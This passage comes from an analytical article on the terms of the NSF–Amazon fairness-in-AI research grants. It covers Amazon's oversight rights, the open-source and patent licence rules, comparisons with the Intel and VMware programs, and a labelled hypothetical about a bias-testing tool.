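If teams followed the stricter rule, Amazon would have learned little from their reports that it could not read elsewhere. But an adviser who cannot hear about unpublished work is not much use, and someone reviewing a project on site would find it hard to avoid seeing some. Teams may well have told Amazon more than the stricter rule allowed, especially when they had asked for its advice.

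Amazon had its own reasons to want such rules, because a company that receives other people's confidential information may later be accused of stealing it. In its *Frequently asked questions* on the Amazon Research Awards, a separate grant program, Amazon asks applicants to leave confidential information out of their proposals. It accepts no duty to keep a proposal secret and reserves the right to implement similar ideas.

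In an email to AIwire responding to Yochai Benkler's criticism, NSF cited the general confidentiality rule and said that advisers needed a team's consent. It did not mention the reports and on-site reviews, or the licence to inventions that Amazon would receive. Someone who read only the email could have concluded that Amazon would have contact with a team only if the team wanted it.

This omission was significant, but NSF was not hiding the terms. It had published them all in the solicitation, and Margetta had discussed the licence with Government Technology and said researchers would know about it "from the moment they apply". Amazon's announcement was also incomplete. In *Amazon and NSF collaborate to accelerate fairness in AI research*, Natarajan (2019) promised open-source tools and public datasets but did not mention a licence for the company.

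### Intel's part in the research it funded

Intel could be much more closely involved in its projects. In the 2019 call on processor design, NSF allowed Intel to pay its own researchers to work on them, part-time or full-time. These researchers would look for results that industry could use, and could be based on campus if the university agreed. Intel's program director and a senior Intel researcher could also "collaboratively oversee the project" with the PI and help manage it day to day. NSF had set the same terms in its 2018 call with Intel.

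Amazon's advisers had no such authority. But the two companies had similar powers to monitor a project. Intel could ask for reports every six months, hold calls with the teams every quarter or more often, and take part in yearly on-site reviews. Intel also agreed to pay researchers' travel costs for any extra meetings it requested. NSF did not specify in the Amazon call who would pay for extra meetings.

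### Changes by 2021

NSF had reworded several of the terms by the 2021 call, and possibly already in 2020.

| Subject | 2019 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's researchers | Could be involved "as advisors" | "may consult on the projects" |
| What a team could tell Amazon | Information it intended to "share widely with other parties" | Information it intended to "share publicly" |
| Software and other support | Amazon could provide it | Amazon could refer teams to "publicly available software" and other support |
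| Meetings of all the teams | Two a year | Up to two a year, online if necessary |

The change from advising to consulting probably made little difference. The new confidentiality wording closed a gap. A team that gave data to a dozen companies under nondisclosure agreements would arguably have shared it widely without making it public.

The change on software mattered most. In 2019, Amazon could give a team a prototype that nobody else outside the company had, but by 2021 it could only point the team to software that was already public. This made teams less dependent on Amazon but removed much of the practical benefit of partnering with a technology company. NSF did not change the rules on reports, on-site reviews or rights in the results.

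### The rules on code

NSF and Amazon required teams to release all the source code they wrote for a project under BSD, Apache or an equivalent open-source licence. These permissive licences let anyone reuse the code, even in a product whose own code is secret.

NSF ruled out copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes software derived from the code to release it under the same licence. The best known is the GNU General Public License (GPL). NSF also excluded milder licences such as the Mozilla Public License, which applies this condition only to the original files and changes to them. It allowed exceptions for teams that needed to take part in established projects under a copyleft licence, but only if both NSF and Amazon agreed.

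The rule favoured companies that sell software. If a team released a bias detector under the GPL, a company that improved it and distributed the result would have to share the improvements, whereas under a permissive licence it could keep them secret. But many companies avoid copyleft code in their products, and a bias detector does little good if vendors won't use it. That is a good reason to encourage permissive licences, but a weaker reason to forbid copyleft.

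Teams also could not build background intellectual property, meaning rights that predated the project and that its results might depend on, or other people's code into their software if it would restrict open-source distribution, unless they had arranged this with both funders in advance. For example, a professor who had given a start-up exclusive rights to an algorithm could not include it in the project's software without such an arrangement. This protected every user, since open code is of limited use if running it requires someone else's permission.

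### Patents and publication

A team could apply for patents if it gave NSF and Amazon a licence to the intellectual property in any "inventions or works of authorship" that came from the research. The licence had four features:

- It was non-exclusive, so the university could also license the invention to others.
- It was worldwide.
- It was royalty-free, so the funders would not pay for their use.
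- It was sub-licensable, so Amazon could pass its permission on, for example to a subsidiary or a customer.

The licence was a good deal for Amazon because it covered the results of the whole project, although Amazon paid for only part of it. It applied to works of authorship, including papers and code, as well as to patents.

However, NSF made the licence a condition of filing for a patent, so a team that did not file for a patent arguably did not have to grant the licence. In that case, Amazon could use the published results on the same terms as everyone else.

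Teams also had to "promptly publish all results, data, and software" from the research. They could hold back data and software describing an invention until they had filed for a patent, because in many countries an inventor who publishes first loses the right to one. NSF set no limit on the length of this delay.

The call gave Amazon no right to approve or delay a paper. For a team whose findings might embarrass the company, this was probably the most valuable protection after the independent selection of projects. If Amazon had asked for such a right in its separate agreement, the team could have cited its duty to publish promptly.

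### Where the terms came from

Most of these terms predate the Amazon program. NSF had used nearly the same text, including the same list of excluded licences, in its 2018 call with Intel, which closed four months before the Amazon program began. It used that text again in the 2019 version.

The Amazon version was better for the public than the Intel calls in two respects. It added a duty to publish promptly, and it gave the patent licence to NSF as well as the company, whereas the Intel calls gave it to Intel alone. It was worse in one respect, because it gave Amazon an explicit veto over copyleft exceptions, which NSF had not given Intel.

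NSF also had a more open model. In slides for a webinar on a partnership with VMware, NSF told applicants that winners would have to dedicate all intellectual property from the research to the public and release their software under an open-source licence such as Apache 2.0. UIDP also lists "Open Source/Public Dedication" for the 2020 digital infrastructure program with VMware. Under these terms, a university cannot charge for its inventions, but the sponsor gets no rights that its competitors lack.

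Margetta told Government Technology that Amazon would have the same rights to the intellectual property as the federal government. The call did set the same licence for both funders, but that licence was broader than the one the government usually gets. Under the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, a university can keep the patent on an invention it makes with federal money. The government receives a free, non-exclusive, non-transferable licence to use the invention anywhere in the world, or to have others use it on the government's behalf.

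Amazon's licence had no such limits, so the company could use an invention in its business and let others use it for their own purposes. But the Act lets the government, unlike Amazon, require the owner to license an invention to someone else in some circumstances, such as when the owner is not putting it to use.

Margetta also said that NSF had evaluated the program to make sure it did not give Amazon a competitive advantage, which the patent terms could have done.

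### An invented example

Suppose a university team builds a tool to test hiring software for bias. The tool relies on a statistics library released under the GPL, and the team wants to patent its new testing method.

The team has to deal with the library first, because distributing the tool with the library built in would require releasing the whole tool under the GPL, which the program forbids. The simplest solution is to find a similar library with a permissive licence. Otherwise, the team needs permission from both NSF and Amazon. It might not get this, because the exception was meant for work on established copyleft projects and the team is starting a new one.

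The team then files its patent application, gives NSF and Amazon their licences, and publishes its results and code. It can release the code under either an Apache or a BSD licence.

Amazon may now use the method on its own hiring software anywhere in the world without paying. It may let its customers use the method too, or write its own version of the tool. It does not have to publish what it learns about its software from the tool. But it cannot stop the university from licensing the method to a competitor.

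A competitor's rights depend on the team's choice of licence. Apache 2.0 expressly lets anyone use the released code without paying for the patents it relies on, but a user who sues, claiming that the code infringes a patent, loses that permission. The usual BSD licences do not mention patents, so the competitor could copy the code without infringing copyright, but the university might still demand payment for the patented method. A court might find that releasing the code implied permission to use the patent, but the competitor could not count on it.

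If the university owns both the code and the patent, the position is as follows:

| | Amazon | Competitor, Apache code | Competitor, BSD code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using the team's code | Free | Free | No copyright fee, but patent rights uncertain |
| Writing its own version of the patented method | Free | Probably needs a patent licence | Probably needs a patent licence |

A large company may want to write its own version of research code to suit its systems. Amazon could do this for free, while a competitor might have to pay or negotiate.

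The advantage was probably small in practice. Many fairness methods are largely mathematical, and mathematical ideas are hard to patent in the United States. A team could also avoid the problem by not seeking a patent. Still, NSF could have removed the advantage by using the VMware terms.

### Amazon's unpublished agreements

The solicitation does not contain the full terms of an award, because each team also had a separate contract or gift agreement with Amazon. Neither Amazon nor any university appears to have published any of these agreements.

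These agreements may have added substantially to the terms. A contract, for example, could have made payments depend on the reports or defined which Amazon subsidiaries could use an invention. A team that received a gift might still have had to grant the patent licence, because NSF allowed either its own grant or Amazon's agreement to include it.

The Amazon Research Awards have more generous terms on this point. According to Amazon, they are unrestricted gifts that do not transfer or license any intellectual property. These are the current terms, and the 2019 terms may have been different. But the awards are much smaller, and a typical budget supports one or two graduate students for a year.

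Even so, it is odd that Amazon asks for no rights in research it funds alone, but received them in projects for which the public often paid more than half. Researchers who take the gifts have less independence in other ways, because a panel of Amazon staff chooses the winners and assigns each project an Amazon research contact, whether or not the researcher asked for one.
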